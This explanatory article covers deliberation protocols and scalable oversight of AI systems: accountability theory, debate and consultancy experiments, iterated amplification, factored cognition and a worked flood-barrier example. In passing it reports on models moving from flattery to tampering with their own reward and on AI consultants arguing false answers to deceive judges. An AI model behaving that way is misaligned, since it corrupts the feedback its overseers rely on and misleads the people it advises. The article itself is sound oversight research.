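# Deliberation protocols for AI systems and whether structured answers make them accountable

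## What problem is a deliberation protocol meant to solve?

A deliberation protocol is a fixed sequence of steps that an AI system must follow and record when it answers a question. Typically the system splits the question into parts, gives a reason for each, responds to objections and leaves a record that others can check. The idea borrows from AI safety research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do, and from the study of government, where scholars have long asked what it takes for an official to answer for a decision. There is no agreed standard, and researchers have published several such procedures that differ on who asks the questions, what goes into the record and what counts as passing.

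### An answer the reader cannot check

Suppose someone with no legal training asks a language model whether a contract is enforceable and gets a firm yes with well-written reasons. A wrong answer would probably have read just as well. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested 192 people in roughly this position. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. On their own they got 55% right, a little better than chance. They could then question a language model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. After the conversation, the probability they assigned to the model's answer had risen from 53% to 81%. It rose less when the model was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes, but it still rose.

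In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) describe the general problem as how a user can decide whether to accept an argument that the user could not have produced. Asking for an explanation doesn't solve this, because a plausible explanation can accompany a false claim. The stakes also rise as the system becomes more useful. In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) gave the example of a model that proposes candidate drug molecules for a new disease. If nobody can tell when such proposals are reliable, they are of little use, even if many of them are good.

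The same weakness does more damage in training. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Raters who cannot tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one will reward both, and their mistakes may teach the model a habit. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, point out that for this practice to continue, the feedback must stay accurate even as models pass expert level. They cite evidence that models which learn to exploit a faulty training signal in small ways, such as flattery, can go on to larger exploits, including tampering with their own reward.

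Scalable oversight methods let a person or weaker model, called the judge, supervise a system that knows more or reasons better than the judge does. The judge decides whether the system's answers are right. Most deliberation protocols are in effect scalable oversight methods whose designers want the answer to be accountable as well as correct.

### What accountability consists of

People use "accountable" loosely, often to mean open or well behaved. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Writing about the European Union, he wanted a definition narrow enough to establish whether a given official or agency was accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its actions to a forum. The forum can question the actor and judge it,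 and that judgement may have consequences for the actor.

The explanation must be owed to somebody in particular, so an agency that publishes whatever it likes to the world at large has not yet accounted for anything. Questioning lets the forum dispute the information or the legitimacy of the conduct, and judgement means that the forum reaches a view. Bovens held that the mere possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes them, separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". He counted bad publicity and lost office as consequences, as well as fines, and he allowed for forums such as ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but can report to a parliament that puts pressure on the agency. Transparency alone does not meet the definition, because a public document may never be scrutinised by a forum.

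In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) describes accountability as a chain: a request for an explanation, a response, discussion, judgement, sanction and finally an update to the AI system. He notes that work on accountable AI usually concentrates on the request and the response and often leaves out discussion. He also states that there is no accountability without a sanction. Nobody can fine a language model, and in Kun's scheme the forum questions a responsible party, such as the company that built or runs the system. Retraining is perhaps the closest thing to a consequence for the model itself.

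A deliberation protocol can therefore provide the explanation and a chance to ask questions. It can also help a forum judge the answer if the forum is competent to do so, but the participants facing contract law mostly were not. Consequences have to come from institutions outside the protocol. A forum must also decide whether to judge the actor's process or its outcome, since a careful process can still produce a wrong answer.

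### What a fixed format could add

Anyone can already ask a chatbot for its reasons and argue with them, so the case for fixing the steps of that exchange in advance depends on the weaknesses of free conversation.

Models are hard to rank when each explains itself in its own way and at its own length. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) put nine models through the same questioning on 200 moral dilemmas and scored every defence on the same criteria. A model could score well arguing from either consequences or duty, provided its argument held up. Average scores ran from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring the criteria separately also showed weaknesses that a single overall grade would have hidden. Models almost never gave irrelevant reasons, and when a defence failed, it was usually because the reasons were not enough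 to support the conclusion.

A fixed record can also expose what is missing. In ordinary prose, a writer can drop an awkward objection without anyone noticing. Mashayekhi (2026) observes in *Auditable Public Artifacts for Model-Independent Deliberation* that a chat transcript does not in itself define what was claimed, what evidence was admitted or which objections remain open. Mashayekhi's specification gives claims, evidence and objections separate entries and forbids a final decision that omits an unresolved objection marked as blocking.

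A deliberation protocol is also meant to make errors easier to find. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an organiser reviewing a model's claim that a conference schedule is free of conflicts. Reading the whole schedule and its supporting argument is tiring, but checking whether one speaker appears in two rooms at once is easy, and a failed check shows exactly where the problem lies. The format makes each check manageable, but the reader still has to do enough of them. If the organiser checks one of fifty requirements at random and only one is violated, the chance of catching it is 2%.

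Most of these advantages have not yet been shown in practice. Zhang and colleagues proved theorems and ran simulations in which a second model took the human's place. Henselmans and colleagues used two language models as scorers and brought in people only where the two disagreed about whether a defence had failed. Mashayekhi states that tests of a single implementation do not establish accuracy. None of the three measured whether people using the protocol made better decisions.

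The three also describe different things. Zhang and colleagues call their procedure a deliberation protocol, and it develops a 2025 formulation by Zhang and Sedoc, but it covers only one person checking one model's claim, which must be definitely true or false. Henselmans and colleagues chose questions with no agreed answer. Mashayekhi's document, dated 12 August 2026, is the closest to a proposed technical standard, and it concerns records that several AI systems exchange. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Mashayekhi is an independent researcher, and the draft is labelled "experimental" and expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

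### Three things with similar names

Many current models write out working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text has no set format and outsiders often cannot read it, though it can look like a record of deliberation. In tests by Henselmans and colleagues, GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning encrypted, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned only summaries. Every model whose reasoning or summary they could score used a different type of argument in its answer than in its reasoning on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. One model classified all the arguments, so some of those mismatches may come from its own inconsistency. A deliberation protocol concerns the justification that a model gives to a reader. Mashayekhi explicitly separates this justification from private reasoning by requiring that a reviewer be able to audit a decision from the public record alone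 and that no participant demand another's private chain of thought.

"Deliberative alignment" is a training method that OpenAI used to teach its o-series models the text of its safety rules (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024). OpenAI first trained a model on examples whose chains of thought referred to the rules, then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model with access to the rules helped grade the results. In OpenAI's example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the request, works through the relevant policy in its private reasoning and refuses. Researchers still use the term this way. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), for example, covers the transfer of such reasoning from stronger models to weaker ones. The method aims to make models behave more safely, but it gives users no procedure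 for questioning the reasons. The online essay *Legitimate Deliberation* is even less concerned with such questioning, since it considers what qualities of reasoning would justify trusting an AI without checking its claims at all.

The third practice with a similar name is citizen deliberation supported by software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses systems such as Pol.is and Remesh, which gather contributions from far more people than a citizens' assembly could seat. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that the tools for this already exist and that the obstacles are political and bureaucratic. In this practice, people deliberate and software helps them. Another difference follows from Bovens's definition, because he treats consultation as an input to a decision and accountability as something that comes afterwards.

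Some proposals share the purpose of a deliberation protocol but don't set out a procedure. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft guidance under which a model would question how a user has framed a high-stakes choice and disagree openly where it should, but it prescribes no steps and requires no record. Its author, who spent only a couple of days on the exercise, found that current systems often began detailed analysis without the context it required.

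### How researchers score oversight methods

To test whether a method helps, experimenters need questions to which they know the answer and the judge does not. To create this gap, some hide a text from the judge and show it to the AI system, some use a weaker model as the judge, and others recruit people without the relevant training. They usually score the method by the share of questions the judge ends up answering correctly. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions with an answer key, which is a limitation for anyone who wants protocols for moral or political advice.

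*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi, Rein and colleagues, 2023) introduced a comparison called consultancy. One AI system, or a person playing its part, argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and human consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Researchers mainly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. A judge who believed every consultant would score 50%, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline.

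In open consultancy, the AI system argues for the answer it prefers, which is much closer to how people use a chatbot. Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and found them equally convinced whether the consultant had picked the right answer or the wrong one. Training on such verdicts could reinforce the consultant's errors.

Open consultancy also needs a stricter comparison, the deference baseline, which is the accuracy a judge would reach by always accepting the model's answer. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but the model alone was right on 75% of the questions. Participants' oversight therefore added nothing, since they would have done better by copying the model's answers.

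The baseline gets harder to beat as the model gets more accurate. On a two-choice question, a judge gains a point by rejecting a wrong answer and loses one by rejecting a right answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, right answers outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so the judge comes out ahead only by rejecting wrong answers at more than three times the rate of right ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, the rate must be more than nineteen times as high. A protocol that helped people supervise last year's model can therefore fall below the baseline with a more accurate model this year, even if people judge just as well as before.

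However, accuracy can also mislead, because it can favour a protocol that involves no oversight. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a truthful model and a weak judge, OpenTrust would beat any real oversight method on accuracy. They propose measuring instead how much a model gains by arguing for the truth. The model argues for the true answer and, separately, for the false one, and the score is the difference between the logarithms of the judge's belief in each answer when the model argues for it. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, the score is about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero, however often the model is right, because the judge believes both arguments equally. The measure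 assumes that a model told to argue falsely behaves like a model that wants to deceive, which may not hold.

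## What does such a protocol require of a model, step by step?

Published deliberation protocols use different terms and order their steps differently, but they require much the same material. The eight steps below are a composite that no single specification lists in exactly this form, though each step has a counterpart in at least one. Each should expose a mistake that is easy to miss in ordinary prose.

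| Step | What the model must write down | Failure it should expose |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | The question in precise terms, including the options and the time period | A good answer to the wrong question |
| Split it | Sub-questions whose answers together settle the main one | A consideration that nobody looked at |
| Answer each part | An answer with its evidence, the source of that evidence and a confidence level | A guess that looks like a measurement |
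| Name the assumptions | Whatever the answer takes for granted | A premise the reader would reject |
| Raise the strongest objections | The best case against the draft answer, with a reply or a revision | A one-sided argument |
| Identify the crux | The claim whose reversal would change the answer, and how far it would have to move | A fragile answer that looks secure |
| Conclude | An answer that follows from the parts, with a confidence level | A conclusion that ignores the working |
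| Record what stays unresolved | Open objections, missing evidence and reasons to reopen the question | Doubts that disappear from the summary |

The order matters mainly in two places. The objections should come before the conclusion, because a model that has already stated a conclusion may defend it and list objections only as a formality. The crux has to come after the objections, because an objection can alter how wrong a figure must be to change the answer.

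### A worked example

Suppose a town council asks a model whether to buy a flood barrier. The barrier costs 12 million and would last 40 years. A flood would cause 30 million of damage, and the town's engineer puts the chance of one at 2% a year. (The town and its figures are fictional.)

"Should we buy it?" could mean several things, such as whether the town can afford the barrier or whether it is better than other defences. The model restates the question as whether the barrier would prevent more than 12 million of flood damage during its life. A councillor who wanted a comparison with other defences can object before anyone does the arithmetic.

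The model then splits the question into the price of the barrier, the damage a flood would do, the share of that damage the barrier would prevent and the yearly chance of a flood. It gives a source and a confidence level for each. The price comes from a supplier's quotation, so confidence is high, while the damage figure comes from an insurer and is less certain. The 2% yearly chance of a flood is based on a single flood in 50 years of records. If the model didn't have to give its sources, the 2% would seem as reliable as the 12 million.

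The draft answer is easy to calculate. A 2% yearly chance of losing 30 million is an expected loss of 0.6 million a year, or 24 million over 40 years, which is twice the barrier's price of 12 million. The barrier would break even at a yearly flood chance of 12 ÷ (30 × 40), or 1%. Even if the engineer's estimate were double the true figure, the town would not lose money.

The model next states the assumptions behind the calculation. These are that the barrier stops all the damage, costs nothing to maintain and faces the same flood risk throughout its life, and that a million saved in the fortieth year is worth a million today.

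The strongest objection is to that last assumption. Public bodies usually discount future benefits, because they could have used the money for something else in the meantime. At a discount rate of 3%, a saving of 0.6 million in year *n* is worth 0.6 ÷ 1.03ⁿ million today. The total over 40 years is 0.6 × (1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.03, or about 13.9 million, which raises the break-even chance from 1% to about 1.73%.

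The barrier still pays for itself, but its net benefit has fallen from 12 million to 1.9 million, and the flood probability is now the crux. If the true yearly chance is 1.5%, the discounted benefit is only 10.4 million and the town loses money. The town's records can't show which figure is right, because the probability of exactly one flood in 50 years is 37% if the yearly chance is 2% and 36% if it is 1.5%. A councillor with limited time should therefore ask for a better flood study rather than check the supplier's quotation.

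The model can now conclude that the barrier is worth buying if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds about 1.7%, and that the best current estimate of that chance is 2%, with low confidence. It should also list the maintenance cost and the discount rate as unresolved, which a protocol that allowed only one crux would prevent. The margin is now so thin that either figure could reverse the answer. Maintenance of more than about 80,000 a year would eliminate the net benefit, as would a discount rate of 4%, which lowers the benefit to 11.9 million.

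A short answer such as "yes, it saves 24 million and costs 12 million" gives the same recommendation, and its arithmetic is correct. The longer record is useful because the council can see from it what could make the recommendation wrong. However, it shows this only because the model thought of discounting. A weaker model might have objected that construction would disrupt traffic, replied that the disruption would be temporary, and completed all eight steps without finding the problem.

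### Who raises the objections, and what happens to them

Published specifications differ considerably in the steps they require. The oldest one considered here, *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue* (McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, 2007), predates language models. It describes a protocol, intended to suit software agents, for two or more participants who have to agree on an action. The protocol has eight stages: Open, Inform, Propose, Consider, Revise, Recommend, Confirm and Close. Any participant may object to anything.

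*A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001) sets out an earlier version of the rules. Participants must discuss the question before anyone proposes an action, and this stage covers goals, constraints, relevant facts and the criteria for judging proposals. Someone must make a proposal before anyone can assess, revise or recommend one. Confirmation can come only after a recommendation. Apart from a few such restrictions, participants can return to any stage except the opening as often as they like.

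In their example, three participants discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. One proposes banning sales, and another replies that a ban would be expensive. The first then suggests limiting use, a third participant judges this impractical, and the first goes back to preferring a ban. Hitchcock and colleagues deliberately allowed this circling, drawing on the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who thought that the proper response to a good objection is often to change the proposal. In the flood case, the discounting objection might lead the town to price a smaller barrier instead of just accepting or rejecting the original one.

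Any participant can ask another to justify a statement, and the other must then defend it or retract it. Nobody may state a preference between two options until someone has evaluated both. These rules suit anyone who wants reasons on demand, but they are less useful to a reader who arrives later. Retracting a statement deletes it from the public list of the speaker's commitments, so a reader with only that list can't tell that the speaker changed position. The protocol also requires unanimity, so it can't reach a decision while anyone still dissents.

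Mashayekhi's draft specification, by contrast, requires every accepted entry to stay in the record permanently. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one. The specification defines seven types of entry, for claims, evidence, objections, revisions, decisions, failures and termination. Software computes each entry's identifier from its contents, so an entry whose text was changed would no longer match its identifier. The model does not have to disclose how it arrived at an entry.

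A model must also label every piece of evidence as an observation backed by an execution log, material from an outside source, a model's own analysis or an untested hypothesis. It may not present its own estimate as an independent measurement. In the flood case, the river records would count as external evidence and the 13.9 million figure as model analysis. A majority vote cannot override an objection marked as blocking, and if the participants deadlock, the relevant blocking objections must stay in the record.

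An experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) shows why a protocol needs a rule that failures must be visible. The researchers had pairs of AI judges discuss which of two responses was better. When the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it entered "A", and when it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. Pairing a small judge with a much stronger one appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. The researchers couldn't say how much of this came from the discussion, because they hadn't kept the raw responses or recorded which ones the software had failed to read.

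Mashayekhi leaves the number and order of rounds open, so the draft specifies a record more than a procedure. It doesn't require anyone to look for objections, so a final decision to buy the barrier would pass even if nobody had mentioned discounting. It has also had little practical testing. One exchange among different models completed twelve rounds, while a more demanding attempt stopped at the second. Farley (2026) had submitted a draft on a related kind of record, *Knowledge Units for Multi-Model Deliberation*, in April, four months before Mashayekhi's.

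*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes Deliberative Collective Intelligence (DCI), in which four AI agents, called delegates, discuss a problem. One frames the problem, one looks for new options, one challenges the others and one combines their ideas. Each first gives its view privately, so that the earliest speaker does not set the direction for everyone.

The delegates then communicate through 14 types of move, such as proposing, challenging, citing evidence and changing position. The software rejects a badly formed move and prompts the delegate for another. Prakash sorts the moves into six families and justifies each by what would go wrong without it. Without questions and challenges, for example, a group can agree on something that nobody has tested. Without moves for citing evidence and changing one's mind, the group produces what Prakash calls "fake certainty".

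Each delegate scores the remaining options against agreed criteria. The software multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, the delegate's confidence, the strength of its evidence and its relevance to the criterion, then adds up the results. Since delegates supply their own confidence figures, an overconfident delegate gets too much influence. If two rounds, the default limit, produce no clear winner and serious objections remain, a series of tie-breaking rules picks an option anyway.

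The session ends with a decision packet, which contains the chosen option and its rationale, unresolved objections, a minority report with the views of dissenting delegates, next actions and the conditions for reopening the question. The packet should also state whether the tie-breaking rules forced the decision, because they did so in 51% of sessions in Prakash's tests.

### Complete records with nothing in them

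A specification can make a model fill in a field, but it's much harder to make the model write something useful there. The format proposed in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) records what an AI agent claimed, what evidence it offered, what it tested and what is still missing. Its main rule is that the agent may not store a memory or approve a plan until such a record exists. Chang and Chang state that the format does not itself improve reasoning, and compare it to a flight recorder, which doesn't fly the aircraft. They describe how other software could use the records but leave testing to future work.

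In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examines how much of a record's quality software can check. Brandes holds that a reader should be able to use the record of a decision to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat the reasoning and challenge it, and derives from this ten questions that the record must answer. Most resemble the steps above, but some are new. One is what the decision does not establish. In the flood case, the record should state that the barrier has passed a cost test and that nobody has compared it with other defences. Another is where a reader should send a challenge, which a model cannot settle for itself.

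Brandes then emptied three sample records as far as an existing format, also by Brandes, allowed. The records were still valid with all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions left blank. Stricter checks caught the blanks, but no check caught a record that Brandes had falsified by changing a split vote to a unanimous one. Detecting that would take a second source, such as the voting system's own log.

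Another sample record truthfully described a wrong decision. The mistake was applying a rule to a change made before a clinical trial had begun enrolling patients, when the rule covered only changes made after that point. This record also passed every check, but a reader who applied the stated rule to the listed dates would get a different answer and would know where to complain. A good record gives someone who was not there a chance to find such a mistake, though it doesn't prevent it.

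Brandes also looked at 25 statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts, as European Union law requires. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". Brandes concludes that requiring a field gets it filled in but does not ensure that the entry answers the question. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked its work.

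A language model is unlikely to leave a field blank or write "empty" in it. It can always produce a paragraph that reads like a serious objection but doesn't affect the conclusion. A generic check would accept that paragraph as readily as the discounting objection, so someone who knows the subject well enough still has to read it.

### Whether structure improves the answers

Prakash tested DCI on 45 tasks, including software design, policy analysis and risk assessment. He compared it with a single agent, four agents debating without rules, a vote in which an AI judge chose among four independent answers, and self-consistency, in which one model makes several attempts and the system selects the best. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the results from 1 to 10 without being told which system had produced them. Computing use is measured in tokens,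 the fragments of text that models read and write.

| System in Prakash's test | Average quality | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 3,809 |
| Voting | 8.78 | 31,987 |
| Self-consistency | 8.65 | 21,249 |
| DCI | 8.24 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 9,458 |

DCI produced a decision packet in every case and a minority report in 98% of cases. Since the program's last step is to assemble the packet, these figures mostly show that the program ran as designed. DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 0.60 points lower on overall quality (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 1.06 points lower).

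The result depended heavily on the task. DCI scored 9.56 and the single agent 9.25 on problems that required combining scattered information, but there were only five of these. On five routine tasks, DCI scored 5.39 and the single agent 7.88, because the delegates invented disagreements about questions with clear answers. With the routine tasks excluded, DCI beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points. Some structure seems to help when several models discuss a question, but on most kinds of task, asking one model once would have given Prakash better results.

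A less prominent result complicates the case for using the structure to improve accountability. The single agent's answers mentioned an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections, while DCI's mentioned 4.3 and 3.8, even though DCI had a dedicated challenger and a reserved place for dissent. A longer list of objections is not necessarily a better one, however.

It is also unclear which parts of DCI help. Prakash removed the specialised roles, the typed moves and the procedure for reaching a decision, one at a time, and average quality rose slightly each time. None of the increases was statistically significant, and the reduced versions ran on only 25 of the tasks. Prakash suggests that errors early in a long procedure can spread to later stages, and that the rules may constrain a model that would have written a coherent answer without them.

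The results are less informative about a single model following the eight steps. Prakash's single agent also had instructions to reason carefully and a structured output format, so the test compared a simple structure with a very elaborate one. Prakash had turned off the models' private reasoning because it interfered with the software that read their replies. Current models that reason at length before answering might handle a complicated procedure better, or might need it even less.

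*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) found that deliberation among models did far worse than having one model pick the best draft answer. Kaushal and Singh collected drafts for 270 questions from five small models and repeated the exercise with three random seeds, which vary the models' output. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked the best. This won 82.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the best of three deliberation protocols, which used about two and a half times as many tokens. The other two won 3.2% and 0.6%.

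These numbers are less decisive than they look because the grader was also GPT-4o. In the baseline condition, it judged an answer it had already picked as the best of five, which gave the baseline a large built-in advantage. Claude 3.5 Haiku regraded the answers and agreed with GPT-4o 68.4% of the time. The main score measured which response the grader preferred, even though the questions had reference answers. The four win rates also add up to about 100%, so they look like shares of a four-way contest, although Kaushal and Singh describe pairwise comparisons.

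Two of the three protocols involved little that most people would call deliberation. In one, GPT-4o-mini ranked the drafts, and in the other it scored them against a list of criteria. Only the best-performing protocol had models defend the drafts and answer each other. The experiment gives developers good reason to try simple selection before building a committee of models, but it doesn't test a procedure in which a model has to state its assumptions or identify the crux.

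For a single model, the closest evidence comes from studies of much simpler formats. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act (2026)* reports that when a prompt required small models to put their answer between two tags, they replied in two lines with no reasoning, and their accuracy on answerable questions was between 46% and 78%. With a natural prompt, they reasoned first and got 89% to 99% right. The rigid format also produced misleading confidence figures, with stated confidence averaging 84% across seven versions of the trained model while accuracy was 57%. This is a reason to be wary of the confidence levels that a protocol requires, unless someone has compared them with how often the model is right.

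In *The Format Tax (2026)*, a required structure raised accuracy in only a few cases, mostly by giving the model somewhere to reason. On one set of logic puzzles, 16% of one model's free-form responses were guesses with no working, and a compulsory reasoning field prevented this. Two other models improved by 4–13%, apparently because the template helped them keep track of the constraints. Both studies suggest that a protocol should let the model work through the problem before it fills in the conclusion, though neither tested anything as long as the eight steps.

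Language models graded both of the larger experiments, and no human readers took part. Prakash lists human evaluation as future work. Kaushal and Singh's grader compared only the final responses, so a protocol could not get credit for producing a clear record of the debate. A council might reasonably accept a slightly worse recommendation if the record made its mistakes easier to find. To test whether the record does this, someone would have to plant an error in the flood calculation, give some councillors the short answer and others the full record, and count how many in each group noticed the error.

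## How does splitting a question into parts help a person check the answer?

The main argument for decomposition as a form of oversight is that a person who can't check a whole answer may be able to check each part of it, given the answers to the smaller parts it depends on. A councillor who couldn't say whether the flood barrier was worth 12 million could still check that 0.6 million a year for 40 years comes to 24 million. A colleague could compare the 2% flood risk with the river records, and someone else could take both results as given and check whether the recommendation follows from them. The Knight First Amendment Institute applies the idea to AI summaries of what thousands of citizens have said, and suggests dividing the work until a human could reliably oversee each piece.

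Splitting a question into parts helps a person check the answer only if the parts are easier to check than the whole and correct parts add up to a correct answer.

### Iterated amplification and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification, a method for training models on questions that no person could answer or judge unaided. A person receives a question, asks a copy of the model several sub-questions that would help, and then writes an answer. Developers train the model to predict the person's final answers.

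At first the model answers at random, so it can learn only from questions the person can answer alone. Once it has learned those, the person can break slightly harder questions into parts the model can answer. The model learns from the new answers, becomes a better assistant, and the cycle repeats. The person and the model together only have to do slightly better than the model alone, because any improvement gives the model something to learn.

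Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system, when evidence about long-term results would take ten years to arrive. A person could ask copies of the model to compare the usefulness, cost and risks of each design, then split cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. Combining the answers requires value judgements, such as how much risk to accept. The model is supposed to learn these judgements from how the person combines the answers.

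Their much simpler experiments used five algorithmic puzzles and replaced the person with a hand-written program. In one puzzle, the model was given a rule σ for rearranging up to 64 items and had to find where an item would end up after many repetitions. The program split the problem in half, since repeating the rule 2*k* times is the same as repeating it *k* times and then *k* times again: σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). The model learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program per puzzle, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting, because each answer depended on several others being correct. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up real questions.

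The method also leaves the user of the finished model with no record of sub-questions and answers to check. The sub-questions exist only during training, and the finished model answers directly and may reach its answer in a completely different way. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the person, with the model's help, inspects the model whenever its training target changes.

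Christiano also described an idealised version in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. This arrangement is called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano considered it the best available way to specify a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems.

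A reader asked how the process would ever end, since every Hugh could pass the question on. Another replied that each Hugh should answer whatever he can and split only what he can't, so that the questions keep getting smaller. A third asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if every Hugh had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, but the third reader doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether many people with a day each can build an understanding that takes one person years, and the total amount of work doesn't settle that question.

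### People who saw only a fragment

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested an approach it called factored cognition, in which people solve a problem through small, self-contained pieces of work without needing to see the rest. Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. In all but one, the groups worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Participants usually had 90 seconds with one fragment of the problem, which they could answer or split further. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

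In a parallel experiment, programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles and left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 puzzles and solved four. Some of the programmers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so it is hard to say how much of the failure came from dividing the work. Ought described both experiments as exploratory.

Ought then switched from splitting the work of answering to splitting the work of checking, which is much closer to what a deliberation protocol needs. Its *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who had to decide what a music review said but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review defended different answers. One of them was trying to deceive the judge, but neither could misquote the review. The judge could ask up to six questions. For each one, a new judge had to decide which expert's reply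 was honest, and could ask further questions if necessary. One of the resulting trees of questions ran for more than two months and 195 assignments without reaching a decision. Ought responded by having the experts agree on a single branch to explore, as in some forms of debate. It said that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

Ought (2020) reported a more controlled test using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built a case for the claim from subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Participants judged individual steps without seeing the others. One participant might see a subclaim and its quotations, while another judged whether the main claim would follow if all the subclaims were true. One step that seemed unlikely to be valid was enough to reject the whole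 claim.

There were 49 usable claims, 24 true and 25 false. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method classified 69% correctly, accepting ten true claims and one false one. But Ought chose the rule for combining participants' ratings after seeing the results, and other rules gave 55% or 59%. Under the rule Ought used to study the mistakes, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. Participants often disagreed widely about the same step. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Owain_Evans, 2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong, where the commenter Wei Dai thought they did not seem very conclusive and could find no later update.

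### Summaries of books and questions about papers

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). They cut novels into passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one, then summarise groups of those summaries until it had one summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing between its attempts at each level, and they didn't need to read the book to do this. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same feedback from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

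For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and a little over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's.

The full-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level. Raters compared each summary only with the text directly below it, which was often another summary. If a passage summary got a fact wrong and the next summary repeated it accurately, the second rater had no reason to object, so the error could pass every later check and reach the final summary. The tree does make such an error easier to trace, because a reader who doubts a fact can follow it down to the original passage. Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so they no longer need the tree to summarize it,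 but a person who hasn't read the novel might still need it to check the summary.

Ought's later work used decomposition to answer questions about research papers. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues began with a simple program that picked the most relevant paragraph and had a model answer from it. They ran the program on papers for which they had the correct answers, looked for the step that had failed, improved that step and tried again.

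One task was to say whether a clinical trial had used a placebo. In all 14 cases that the original program got wrong, it had failed to pick the passage that gave the answer most clearly. When the model examined every paragraph and its answers were then combined, accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%.

| Task in Reppert and colleagues' study | Original program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
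| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

A simple keyword search got 94% on the first task, so not much of that gain required a sophisticated decomposition. The most elaborate part of the new program, which reasoned about each group of patients in the trial, contributed almost nothing to the gain. More importantly, the developers knew which answers were wrong before they looked for the cause. Their results show that visible steps help people locate a known error, but a council reading about a flood barrier doesn't know whether there is an error to find.

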